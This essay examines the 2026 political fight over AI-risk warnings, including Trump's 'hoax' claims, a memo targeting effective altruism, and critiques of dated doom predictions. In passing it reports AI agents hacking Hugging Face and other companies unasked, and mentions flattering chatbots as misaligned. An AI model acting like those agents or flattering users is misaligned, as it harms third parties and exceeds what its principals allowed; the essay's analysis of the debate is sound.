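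In May, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap an executive order that would have required a long government review of AI models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were unhappy, and Trump later signed a shorter version at their urging. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced his resignation on X on 8 September, California time. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote in his post, reproduced in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, that AI's own developers sincerely believe it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to win the race themselves because they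 thought nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon made a claim about his colleagues as well as one about AI, and some of them confirmed the first. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. Hubinger added that current models were not an extinction threat, but that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Their confirmation makes it hard to dismiss the fear as an invention for the public. It is much weaker evidence that the fear is correct, because people who work together tend to pick up one another's views.

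In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei described enormous benefits from AI as well as possible harms, and asked for slower development to give people time to learn how to control AI. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed.

Trump answered in a series of posts on 14 September, calling the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax and comparing it to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. He named himself "the Hoax Buster" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question is fair, but the answer needn't involve a hoax. The leaders might mean what they say, or, as Andreessen thinks, they might expect the rules to hurt their rivals more. The same day, Huang took a call from Trump on stage at a technology conference and put him on speakerphone.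 Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

In another post, quoted in the Hindustan Times article *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, Trump said that the people warning about AI had recently claimed climate change would end the world. Some activists did make claims like that, but climate scientists mostly predicted that the planet would warm, and it has.

On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, offered a milder reading. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying that the hoax was the claim that "you're all going to be dead in 10 years". Most people who worry about AI could agree with Johnson that this claim is false. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is alarming, but someone who accepts it can still think that humanity will probably survive.

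By then the Defense Department had posted a picture of Trump saluting with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its research chief, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Singer at first thought the slogan was satire. He thinks Michael was the first to say publicly that effective altruism was behind Amodei's call to slow down.

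The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, report that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it, though Khaleej Times calls it a White House memo. The memo states that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, under the label "The Anthropic knot". It also mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without directly tying any of them to Dario Amodei. According to Singer, the title calls it opposition research, the damaging material a campaign collects about an opponent. He complains that it digs up his most controversial views on other subjects without showing that they influenced the movement.

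That week Altman and Amodei also appeared before the UN Security Council. Yáñez-Richards reported for the Spanish news agency EFE that both supported international safeguards and said no state or company could manage the risks alone.

The administration was less united than its slogans suggested. Wiles, Bessent and other officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss the risks and possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times. Voters don't seem to have accepted that the danger is a hoax either. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign against "doomers" began. The campaign might have contributed by publicizing the warnings, but news of AI agents hacking companies could easily explain the growth.

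Attacks on the movement continued into the autumn. Khaleej Times reported that by 9 November the New York Post had called it a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Its supporters held a conference in New York in mid-October. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the movement was "on an up right now" after several difficult years.

### Which replies answer the charge

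Some people answer the charge with evidence. Coxon calls the Hugging Face attack and similar events "warning shots". Evidence is the right kind of answer, but this evidence supports some warnings much better than others. The attack shows that AI agents can do serious harm that nobody asked for, but not that they could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon told CNN that current models aren't intelligent enough to cause extinction. His forecast depends on AI systems soon improving themselves faster than people can supervise them, and the attack wasn't a test of that.

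The worries of scientists outside the movement, such as Hinton and Bengio, are also relevant, at least as an answer to the memo's claim that effective altruists built the "pipeline" of doom.

In his essay, Amodei instead asks for time to prevent a disaster, without claiming to know that one is coming. Like the mayor's argument for evacuating the town, his can hold even if the disaster probably won't happen. It depends on estimates of the risk and of what would be lost by slowing down, and a critic may dispute both. A modest delay is easier to defend this way than Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

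The best reply to the charge of self-interest came from Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future and has no apparent stake in the companies. Greer told people not to trust "self-interested billionaires" on policy, but to believe them when they say their technology is dangerous. Greer wants strict regulation that would hold the companies liable for harm they have already done. That demand is hardly a pretext for protecting them from competition, though Andreessen would reply that the companies might welcome strict rules if start-ups found them harder to follow.

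Robinson told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" and stressed how much money still goes to global health. He was right that the movement does more than work on AI, though his funding comparison is doubtful for 2026. His reply is a fair answer to the memo's caricature, but it does not address the charge of alarmism, because people who give most of their money to bednets could still exaggerate the danger of AI.

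Singer mostly defends the movement's record. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), he credits donors with giving $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, although his newspaper column put the sum at $2.6 billion. Either amount would be impressive, but neither is relevant to whether AI is dangerous. His remarks about Trump's low approval rating and cuts to foreign aid aren't relevant to that question either.

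One part of Singer's defence does answer the charge. He points out that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, and that it has since misbehaved repeatedly. People who warn of a catastrophe should gain credit when their predictions of smaller problems come true and lose it when those predictions fail. But he describes "misaligned" as a term for AI's propensity to want to destroy humanity. That is much too strong, since a chatbot that flatters people to win their approval can be misaligned without wanting to hurt anyone.

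Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister, disown the effective altruist label, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked there since its early days, says effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". This may persuade some listeners to consider the argument about AI instead of arguing about the movement's other causes, such as shrimp welfare, but it can't show that the warnings are accurate. It is also unlikely to satisfy people who know about the company's old ties to the movement, because they will wonder why its leaders are so keen to play those ties down.

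### Criticism from people who share the worry

Some of the best criticism of exaggerated warnings comes from people who accept that the danger is real. Singer, who has long criticized the movement's attention to extinction, would rather talk about extremely serious harm from AI, whether or not it kills everyone.

Dates are a common problem. After his resignation, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If that doesn't happen, he won't strictly have been wrong, because he said "could", but most people who remember the date will think he was. The scenario "AI 2027" had the same problem. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but when he published it he put even odds on 2028 or later, which the title couldn't convey.

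Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, criticised Yudkowsky's record on the EA Forum in 2022. Around 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he argued that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. Garfinkel argued that people who defer to Yudkowsky about AI should also consider his earlier confidence about a different catastrophe. Yudkowsky's prediction was dramatic, had a date and was wrong, though it would be unfair to judge an adult only by what he wrote at 20.

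OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2 is a less clear case. In February 2019 the company held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The decision may have been a reasonable precaution that proved unnecessary, since the nine-month delay did very little harm and nobody had much experience of releasing such models. GPT-2 was feeble by today's standards, and many people remember the episode as a company raising a false alarm. The headlines that called GPT-2 too dangerous to release were worse than the decision itself, because they presented a tentative worry about fake news as a firm conclusion.

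In a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei criticized some of the people on his own side. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding drastic action without the evidence to justify it. He expected a backlash and wanted people to discuss the risks more soberly. Eight months later Trump was calling him part of a hoax anyway, so careful language gives only limited protection against an opponent who has other reasons to attack.

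Coxon makes the opposite complaint, that senior people soften their fears to sound sensible. He has a point, since a researcher who privately expects a 30% chance of disaster but speaks publicly of "challenges" misleads people too. Hubinger avoided both faults in replying to him by giving a number, calling it a personal view, and saying which systems weren't a threat.
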